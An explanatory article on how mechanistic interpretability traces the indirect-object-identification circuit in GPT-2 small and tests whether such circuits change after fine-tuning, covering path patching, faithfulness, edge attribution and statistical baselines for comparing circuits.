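# How fine-tuning on a narrow task changes the internal circuits of a small language model

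## Attention heads, circuits and the best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a dataset chosen for a purpose, such as legal contracts, computer code or sentences of one grammatical type. It takes little computation compared with the original training and can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it is harder to find out what changes inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, pick one behaviour, find the small set of internal parts that produces it, called a circuit, and work out what each part contributes. Then they fine-tune the model and repeat the analysis. The same parts may still produce the behaviour, others may have taken over, or a part may have stayed in the circuit but changed its function.

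The behaviour that researchers have followed most closely through fine-tuning is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model continues with "Rebecca". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 parts. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned the same model and traced the circuit again. This section explains the model's architecture and then the original circuit, since both are needed to understand what they found.

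### How GPT-2 small processes a sentence

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to the *GPT-2* model card from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token in the vocabulary, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next token, using about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

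At every token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and of its place in the text, and then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in all, followed by a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither the heads nor the MLPs overwrite the vector. They add to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the MLP

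Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one part of the model adds stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it, so a head in layer 8 can use what a head in layer 3 added.

Most of the measurements in this field depend on that additive structure. The model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, to get its logits. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. (A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the vector, so in practice the split is a little less exact.) A head's direct effect is how much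 it raises the logit of "Rebecca" relative to that of "Mark" without any help from later parts of the model. It may also have an indirect effect, by changing what later heads do.

MLPs work on each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, and in IOI a name has to get from the start of the sentence to the end, which is why heads have had most of the researchers' attention. A head does two separable things, and each has its own matrix. The QK matrix (for query and key) settles where the head looks. It compares the vector x_i at the head's own position i with the vector x_j at each position j up to i, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1:

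a_ij = softmax over j of ( x_i · W_QK · x_j / √64 )

The OV matrix (for output and value) settles what the head writes:

output at i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

The head takes vectors from the positions it attends to, weights them by attention, transforms them, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. If the OV matrix turns the vector for "Rebecca" into a higher logit for "Rebecca", the head copies, regardless of where its QK matrix makes it attend. This division between QK and OV is still standard, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) bases its account of attention on it.

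Heads in different layers can also combine. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can influence a later one, which are through the later head's queries, keys or values. The match between the query at one position and the keys at other positions determines where the later head attends, and the values determine what information it moves from there. All three kinds of influence occur in the IOI circuit.

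Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, including the QK and OV matrices, but not its architecture. The model still has the same 144 heads with the same possible connections. A head described as "new" to a circuit after fine-tuning is one of these 144 that contributed little to the behaviour before. A head may attend to different positions because its QK matrix has changed, or write more strongly because its OV matrix has changed. It may also behave differently even if neither matrix has changed, because earlier heads may be giving it different input. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the ordinary next-token objective for between 1 and 100 epochs (passes through the dataset).

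### The task and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from short lists of common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across sentences. In each sentence, the subject's name occurs twice and the indirect object's name, which the model should predict, occurs once. The templates come with the two names in either order, so the model cannot succeed by always picking the second.

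The usual score is the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages about 3.55. (The paper also gives 3.56, over 100,000 prompts.) To see what such a number amounts to, recall that the softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total. In the ratio of two probabilities that total cancels:

p(Rebecca) / p(Mark) = e^(logit difference) = e^3.55 ≈ 35

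The model therefore gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one on a typical prompt. A logit difference of zero would mean equal probabilities, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

The logit difference compares only two names and leaves out the other 50,255 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the right name beat the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%. At odds of 35 to 1, the wrong name has a probability of 1.4% when the right name has 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens. On a stricter test, which requires the right name to be the model's top choice out of the whole vocabulary, GPT-2 small scores roughly 80%; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. A rise in logit difference after fine-tuning therefore means a stronger preference between two names, but not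 necessarily an equal gain in accuracy.

### Ablation, patching and path patching

Formally, a circuit for a behaviour is a subgraph of the model that is enough to produce that behaviour. The nodes of the full graph are the model's heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output. Because every node reads the sum of everything before it, each node has an edge to all the nodes downstream. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

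Researchers test whether a node matters by ablating it, which means disabling it and measuring how the logit difference changes. The crude version sets the node's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the node's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences keep the IOI templates but use three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the garden, Lucy gave flowers to". Because no name occurs twice, the average keeps the grammar but loses the information about who the indirect object is. They averaged separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

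Patching is more selective than replacing a node's activation with an average. It substitutes the activation the node has on another specific input, often a "corrupted" version of the same sentence. If the logit difference falls, the node was carrying information that differs between the two inputs.

Ordinary patching cannot tell a direct effect from an indirect one, because everything after the patched node changes as well. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. Suppose the question is whether head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) acts directly on the logits. The procedure is as follows:

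1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, with L9H9's output taken from the three-name run and every other head held at its original output. The MLPs recompute.
3. Store what now arrives at the receiver, in this case the final state of the residual stream.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the stored value in the receiver's place, let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

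Holding the other heads fixed blocks every path that runs through a third head. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The receiver can also be the query, key or value of a later head, so the technique can be used to trace a circuit backwards, first finding the heads that act on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on back to the input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the technique into a formalism for testing claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

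### The IOI circuit, step by step

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backward from the logits to the early layers, but it is easier to follow forward. The circuit identifies all the names so far, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

In the prompt "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", two **previous token heads** attend one position back from each token. At "and", they attend to the first "Mark" and in effect label "and" as the token that follows "Mark".

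At the second "Mark", two groups of heads detect the repetition. The **duplicate token heads** attend directly to the earlier occurrence of the same token and record its position. The **induction heads** match the current token against the labels left by the previous token heads, so they attend to the "and" that followed the first "Mark". Elhage and colleagues had described this two-head mechanism in very small models, where it continues repeated phrases by making "and" more likely after "Mark" if "Mark and" has already occurred. In IOI, the output of the induction heads instead indicates to later heads where the first "Mark" was. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the output comes to serve this purpose.

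The model predicts the next word at the final word, "to". Four **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) attend from "to" back to the second "Mark", with an average attention weight of 0.51, and copy the information that the duplicate token and induction heads wrote there. They add it to the stream at "to", where it enters the queries of the next heads and makes them attend less to "Mark".

The three **name mover heads** attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. The S-inhibition heads cause them to attend mostly to "Rebecca", with an average weight of 0.59, which raises its logit. When Wang and colleagues used path patching to cut the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries, attention moved back towards the first "Mark". They also tested the copying on its own by applying each name mover's OV matrix directly to the vector for a name. That name was among the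 five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Two **negative name mover heads** also attend to "Rebecca" but lower its logit. The researchers speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, since a confident mistake incurs a high loss in training. The last and largest group is the eight **backup name mover heads**, which contribute little in the intact model but take over the copying when the name movers are disabled.

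| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | "and" | first "Mark" | label for the preceding token |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "Mark" | first "Mark" | position of the first "Mark" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "Mark" | "and" | position of the first "Mark" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | second "Mark" | turns the name movers away from "Mark" |
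| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | "Rebecca" | raises the logit of "Rebecca" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | "Rebecca" | lowers the logit of "Rebecca" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "to" | varies | small while the name movers work |

What exactly do the S-inhibition heads pass on? It could be the name to avoid ("Mark") or the place to avoid (the first name in the sentence). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. With the place right and the name replaced by a random one, the logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 2.45. With the name right and the place wrong, it dropped to −0.99, so that the model now preferred "Mark". With both wrong it reached −3.16, almost a mirror image of normal behaviour. A simple sum fits these results well:

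logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when random. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. It also seems to encode relative position, because lengthening the start of the sentence did not change the logit difference.

The evidence for the seven roles is uneven, which matters for any later claim that a head has changed its role. It is strong for some heads. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, with no names or grammar, L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern. Other heads fit their labels loosely. L5H8 gives "and" less than a tenth of its attention, and L0H10 did not behave as a duplicate token head on the random sequences.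 Wang and colleagues call such heads "fuzzy". The backup heads also differ from one another. Four of them (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) already behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, L11H2 favours the subject, and L9H7 attends to the second "Mark" and writes negatively. Wang and colleagues chose the heads in this group using an effect-size threshold of 2%, which they describe as arbitrary.

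Wang and colleagues also tested the whole account by changing only the prompts, not the model. If GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the indirect object too should cause errors. They repeated it by inserting sentences such as "Rebecca had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts, against 0.7% normally. Inserting a sentence that repeated the subject once more did not hurt performance, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

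### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit's 26 heads perform the task without the other heads. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when every head outside the circuit is ablated. The faithfulness gap is |F(M) − F(C)|. For the IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps about 3.10 of the full model's 3.56, or 87%. These logit differences correspond to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one in the full model and about 22 to 1 in the circuit alone.

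Recovering 87% is a good result for a circuit this small. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Because most of them matter only at one word, Wang and colleagues also counted pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit includes 1.1% of those pairs. But the 87% figure has limits.

The circuit includes only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. Ablating the first-layer MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating all the later MLPs together brings it to −1.1, although ablating any one of them alone does little harm. The circuit therefore depends on the MLPs, but what they do for it is mostly unknown.

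High faithfulness also does not identify a single correct circuit. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller version without the negative name movers, the backups and the fuzzy heads, and its gap from the model was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike after the same heads are ablated in both. The 26-head circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random or a whole role at a time, but it failed badly when they were chosen by a search for the worst case, with circuit and model differing by as much as 3.09. The circuit therefore describes the intact model well but is less reliable for predicting how the model behaves once heads are ablated.

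Finally, the score depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the IOI circuit as a case study and points out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes leaves every connection among the 26 heads in place, including connections missing from the diagram. The 87% is therefore much stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections between them. Faithfulness scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same ablation method.

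### Scoring edges automatically

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took a team of researchers and a good deal of judgement. Automated methods start from the edges instead. The obvious procedure is to patch each edge in turn with its activation on a corrupted sentence, for example one in which "Sally" replaces the second "Mark", and to keep the edges that matter. For GPT-2 small that means 32,491 separate experiments. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced them with an estimate from calculus, which they call edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from node u to node v,

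score = (z′_u − z_u) · (gradient of L with respect to the input of v)

where z_u is the output of u on the clean sentence, z′_u its output on the corrupted one, and L a loss such as the negative of the logit difference. The gradient gives the rate at which L would respond to a tiny change in what v receives, and the bracket gives the size of the actual change. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all the edges at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, as many as the circuit is to have.

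The estimate assumes that L responds in a straight line, and often it does not. On a small model that completes Python documentation, where Syed and colleagues could afford to compute the true patching effects, the scores matched them only weakly (R² = 0.27). A particular trouble is a flat spot: if the gradient happens to be zero at the clean sentence, the edge scores zero, however much a full patch would change the output. Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several inputs on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean sentence, blended as token vectors. This is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

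score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k (gradient at the k-th of m blended inputs)

Five steps are enough in practice. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on most of the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small. IOI was an exception. Measured by logit difference, the circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from true edge-by-edge patching soon passed 0.8. These figures come from ablating edges, so they are not comparable to the 87% from Wang and colleagues.

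Manual and automatic methods also produce different kinds of results. Path patching, followed by a study of each head's attention and output, gives a list of heads and the role of each, though the IOI work left out the MLPs. EAP and EAP-IG treat heads and MLPs alike, but they rank connections without explaining what passes along them. Some researchers apply the same formulas to whole components, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does, which ranks the heads but still doesn't identify their roles. For roles, researchers still rely on the manual analysis. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, checks six automated methods by comparing the top-scoring heads in GPT-2 small with the head types from the original IOI work. Chhabra and colleagues knew of the faster methods but traced their fine-tuned circuits by path patching to stay close to that work, so their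 results can be compared with the original head by head and role by role.

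## When two circuits count as the same

Circuits traced before and after fine-tuning rarely match exactly, so whether they count as the same depends on the criterion. One criterion is that the same parts produce the behaviour, either the same heads or, more strictly, the same edges. Another is that the heads keep their roles, so that each attends to the same kind of token, writes the same kind of information and feeds the same later heads. A third requires only that the model follow the same algorithm (in IOI, discarding the repeated name), whichever heads carry it out.

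One of these claims can hold while another fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed the IOI circuit through the original training of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. The algorithm stayed stable while the individual components fluctuated. A head can also keep its place in the circuit but change its role. After three epochs of training on IOI sentences, Chhabra and colleagues found that L10H10, a backup name mover in GPT-2 small, behaved like an ordinary name mover. The model still solved the task in the same way, and a list of the heads in the circuit would not show the change.

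A list of heads can also hide larger changes. Chhabra and colleagues trained another copy of the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". L9H9 remained important in this copy, but it raised the logit of "Mark" and lowered that of "Rebecca", the reverse of what it did before this training.

Even a role can be too coarse a description. Makou and colleagues cite a study of IOI by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover head carried entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates, although its general job stayed the same. So it makes sense to test parts and roles separately, as *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) did for a larger model. To check a role, researchers have to repeat the measurements that gave the head its label, such as where it attends and whether its OV matrix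 copies names. Checking the parts is easier, and most standard tests check only the parts.

### Overlap of heads or edges

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number of parts that occur in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is the number of heads two circuits share divided by the number of different heads in the two combined. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no heads in common. Suppose a circuit has 26 heads before fine-tuning and 26 after, and 20 heads are in both. Together the two circuits contain 26 + 26 − 20 = 32 different heads, so the index is 20/32 ≈ 0.63. This is lower than the 77% of heads that each circuit shares with the other, because each replacement counts twice in the total of 32, once for the head that left and once for the head that joined.

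An index of 0.63, or 20 shared heads, is far above chance. Two sets of 26 heads chosen at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small would share 26 × 26/144 ≈ 4.7 heads on average, for an index of about 0.10. Two random sets of 500 edges, out of the model's 32,491, would share about eight on average, for an index below 0.01. An index of 0.3 is therefore much further above chance for edges than for heads.

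The Jaccard index also falls when a circuit grows, even if it loses nothing. Prakash and colleagues traced a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and circuits of 175 heads in versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The larger circuits were roughly supersets of the original. If a larger circuit contained all 72 original heads, the index would be only 72/175 = 0.41. It therefore helps to also report the share of the old circuit that the new one contains, which here would be 100%. Makou and colleagues report such a containment measure alongside the index for the same reason.

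### Running the old circuit in the new model

Overlap depends on which heads the discovery method happens to select. A more direct test is whether the heads in the original model's circuit still suffice after fine-tuning. The researcher keeps those heads in the fine-tuned model, with their fine-tuned weights, and ablates all the others.

Prakash and colleagues ran their version of this test on an entity-tracking task. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q"), then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The full Goat-7B, one of their fine-tuned models, got 82% right. With only the 72 heads from the original Llama-7B circuit intact, it got 73%. Ten random baseline circuits with the same number of heads at each token position scored about 1%. The original heads therefore still accounted for most of the fine-tuned model's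 accuracy, but it needed others for its full performance. Chhabra and colleagues ran the original IOI circuit inside their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 small in the same way, and used the shortfall to estimate how much the added heads contribute.

Heads can score high on this test even if their roles have changed. In the copy of GPT-2 small that learned to answer "Mark", the original heads could reproduce the full model's behaviour very closely while doing the opposite of what they did before fine-tuning.

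As with any faithfulness score, the result also depends on whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges. Makou and colleagues measured this effect in five Pythia models, using the edges that the models' circuits shared. Accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 with only those edges intact and 0.51 to 0.99 with all the outgoing edges of the same nodes intact. In the largest model, the difference was 0.85. A circuit can therefore seem to have survived fine-tuning when researchers test its nodes, even if its edges alone are not enough to perform the task.

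### Cross-model patching

Neither test isolates what a single head contributes differently after fine-tuning. For that, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Where ordinary patching uses another sentence, cross-model patching takes the activation from another version of the model on the same sentence, so that any difference in the result comes from training. For one head, the procedure is as follows:

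1. Run the fine-tuned model on a sentence and store the head's attention weights and its output.
2. Run the original model on the same sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run the original model again with the stored activation in place of the head's own, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 2 from that in step 3, and average the result over many sentences.

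The researcher repeats this for each head. The stored activation can be either the attention pattern or the whole output, and the choice matters. Write a for the attention weights, x for the vectors that the head reads, and a prime for anything from the fine-tuned model. At position i, the head then writes:

unpatched: Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

pattern patched: Σ_j a′_ij · x_j · W_OV

output patched: Σ_j a′_ij · x′_j · W′_OV

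Pattern patching changes only the head's attention weights. If the logit difference rises, the fine-tuned model's attention weights work better for the task, even with the original model's vectors and OV matrix. Output patching also brings in the new vectors from earlier layers and the new OV matrix. Neither method shows whether training changed the head's own matrices or only its input.

The two versions can give opposite results. In the copy of GPT-2 small trained to answer "Mark", Chhabra and colleagues found that L8H11, which is not in the original circuit, had become a name mover that copies the subject. Patching its attention pattern into the original model lowered the logit difference, as expected, but patching its output raised it. They explain this by saying that the QK and OV matrices are independent, and that the QK matrix works against the right answer while the OV matrix works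 in favour of it. But by the formulas above, the patched output already includes the new attention pattern, so output patching cannot measure the OV matrix alone. The rise may instead occur because later parts of the original model respond differently to a vector they were not trained to use.

The method assumes that both models encode information in the residual stream in roughly the same way. Otherwise, the patched activation will be noise to the model that receives it. The assumption is plausible after fine-tuning because the new model started from the old one's weights. Prakash and colleagues also have some evidence for it, since activations from their fine-tuned models improved the performance of the original Llama-7B. Two models trained from different random starting weights would not meet the assumption, because a head in one has no natural counterpart in the other.

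### How much circuits differ with no training at all

Suppose the circuits that an automated method finds before and after fine-tuning have an edge overlap of 0.65. Before attributing the difference to fine-tuning, we need to know the overlap between circuits from two runs of the method on the same model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP, EAP-IG and related methods. One experiment used the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They varied several settings of the discovery procedure at the same time, including the scoring formula, the type of intervention and how scores were combined across sentences, and obtained 330 circuits from one unchanged model. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one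 circuit. About half of these were in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 were in at least 30%. Méloux and colleagues count seven edges in over 80% of the circuits, but their list of frequencies has only four above 80% and seven above 70%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, was in 91.5%.

The methods agreed on ignoring more than 98% of the edges and disagreed only about which of the remaining 464 to keep. A careful before-and-after study would also use the same settings throughout, so the more relevant experiment keeps the method fixed and changes only the sentences. Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to do this. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so that some sentences occurred several times and others dropped out, and ran EAP-IG on each. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was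 0.67. It was 0.88 when they generated fresh datasets and 0.89 when they paraphrased the prompts. Bootstrapping gave identical circuits every time for subject-verb agreement in the same model, but an average overlap of only 0.39 for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B.

There is no universal figure for how similar two circuits should be. An edge overlap of 0.65 after fine-tuning on IOI would be unremarkable if the two circuits came from bootstrapped datasets, but would suggest a real change if they came from fresh datasets and the usual overlap was 0.88.

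Circuit discovery is unstable partly because an edge's effect in the model itself varies from sentence to sentence. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual sentences, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An edge whose average score is close to the cut-off can easily be in one circuit and out of the next. The Jaccard index gives such a borderline edge the same weight as the most important one, so overlap can be low even if the most important edges stay the same and only the borderline ones change. Méloux and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

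### Different edges with the same function

Makou and colleagues studied circuits in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a simple copying task in which the model should predict "D" after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tries removing edges one at a time and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Three datasets for each condition and model gave 75 circuits.

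The circuits differed only slightly more between frequency bands than from one run to the next. In Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like GPT-2 small, the average overlap was 0.59 between two circuits from the same band and 0.56 between two from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher looking only at structure could have concluded that the model processes rare words with partly separate components.

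To find out whether the extra edges for a band served that band in particular, Makou and colleagues started from the core of edges that all five conditions shared. They added the edges found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition

If the edges did something specific to rare words, they would help little with common ones, and the ratio would be near zero. In Pythia-160m, accuracy rose by 30.4 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 28.2 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 93%. Across the five models it ranged from 81% to 97%, with the lowest value in the smallest model, which was already poor at the task. (These percentages compare gains from added edges and don't measure a whole circuit's accuracy on unfamiliar words.) The same number of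 random edges added only 1 to 3 points, so the band-specific edges were useful, but they helped about equally across bands. Most of them were also unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of the three runs for their band.

To check whether the test could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues tried it on a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying a token from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table, with the prompt's first token determining which rule applied. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the transfer efficiency between rules was about zero (−0.06). The procedure can therefore tell two mechanisms apart, at least in models built for the purpose.

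Makou and colleagues favour redundancy as the explanation. If the model has several routes for the same information, a method that prunes edges one by one must keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data determine which. Their experiments show that a difference in edges is not enough evidence of a difference in mechanism. However, they changed the input and not the weights, so they do not show that differences after fine-tuning are equally superficial. Makou and colleagues recommend transfer tests for comparisons between versions of a model too.

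### What an experiment can certify about a mechanism

The opposite mistake is to infer that two models work the same way because they perform equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small on IOI with five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained from scratch. The five were trained with the same recipe on the same text and differed only in random seed.

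He and colleagues asked how few heads are enough to switch the model's answer. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so that one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last word with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts and looked for the smallest set with a success rate above 90%.

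| Model | Accuracy on IOI | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | L8H4, L10H10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | L8H0, L10H7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | L8H7, L10H5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | L8H6, L10H0 |
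| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | L8H7, L9H0 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads in the circuit from Wang and colleagues. This is expected because changing the repeated name changes exactly the information that those heads pass on. Three heads are enough here, although the full circuit has 26, because the rest of the model keeps running and only has to use the new information.

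The models thus reached nearly equal accuracy with different numbers of heads. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily in these models, so the appearance of L8H6 in the sets for both GPT-2 small and seed 343 does not show that the two share a head. (A fine-tuned model inherits its numbering from the original, so overlap in heads is informative there.) Layers can be compared, and in all five retrained models the pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. By layer, the retrained models resemble one another more than they resemble GPT-2 small, which OpenAI trained on a different text collection.

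The counts are also sensitive to the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, seeds 49 and 343 need three, and the others still need two. During the second half of one retrained model's training, He and colleagues saw the count at the 95% threshold go from two to three and back to two, while accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%. A researcher who found the same change after fine-tuning could mistake it for a reorganisation of the circuit, when the best pair of heads had only fallen just below the threshold.

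How much evidence does such a claim need? He and colleagues derive a lower bound. Suppose that a set of heads has a true success rate μ and the claim is that μ exceeds a threshold τ. The closest situation in which the claim is false is a success rate of exactly τ, and the information that one trial gives, on average, for telling the two apart is

D = μ · ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

If an experiment is certain to confirm the claim when it is true, and has a probability of at most α of confirming it when it is false, it needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average. With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this minimum is about 70 trials for seed 81 (μ = 0.975) and around 20,000 for GPT-2 small (μ = 0.905). The practical test that He and colleagues devised needed a median of 391 trials for seed 81 and 93,916 for GPT-2 small. When μ is close to τ, the minimum number of trials grows with the inverse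 square of the distance between them, so halving that distance quadruples the minimum.

Researchers usually estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best set. This is risky when there are many candidates, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. This procedure confirmed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

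Showing that a small set of heads suffices takes only one example of such a set, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. In larger language models, He and colleagues needed about a thousand interventions to rule out all single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all pairs. After fine-tuning, it is therefore much easier to show that the original heads are still sufficient than to show that the model has no other way of doing the task.

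### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

Before comparing circuits from the original and fine-tuned models, researchers need to repeat circuit discovery on the original model, using the same method and settings but new samples of sentences. The overlap among these repeated circuits is the baseline for judging the overlap between the original and fine-tuned models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small falls short of that, at 0.67. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, keeping only the edges that most of the runs select. They needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, so many repetitions are not always feasible. Repetition is even less practical when researchers trace circuits by hand, as Chhabra and colleagues did. In such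 work, it is weak evidence of change if a head with a small effect appears in the circuit or drops out of it. This is especially true of the backup name movers, because Wang and colleagues selected them with an arbitrary cut-off.

The comparison also needs a chance baseline, which should match the circuit in more than size. Half of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit are in the last three layers, which contain only a quarter of the model's heads. Two random circuits that each had 13 heads in those layers and 13 in the earlier ones would share 13 × 13/36 + 13 × 13/108 ≈ 6.3 heads on average, compared with 4.7 if layers are ignored. For tests of performance, the equivalent baseline is a set of random circuits with the same number of heads at each position as the real circuit, like those Prakash and colleagues used.

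Finally, a transfer test runs both circuits in both models. Each score should be a fraction of the full model's score, because fine-tuning can raise the logit difference so much that the raw numbers are not comparable. The test that Makou and colleagues used for frequency bands can be adapted to the edges that appear only after fine-tuning, by adding them to the edges that both circuits share and measuring the gain in each model. If they help only the fine-tuned model, training has probably given them a new function. If they help the original model about as much, they were available before fine-tuning, and the discovery method happened to select them only the second time.

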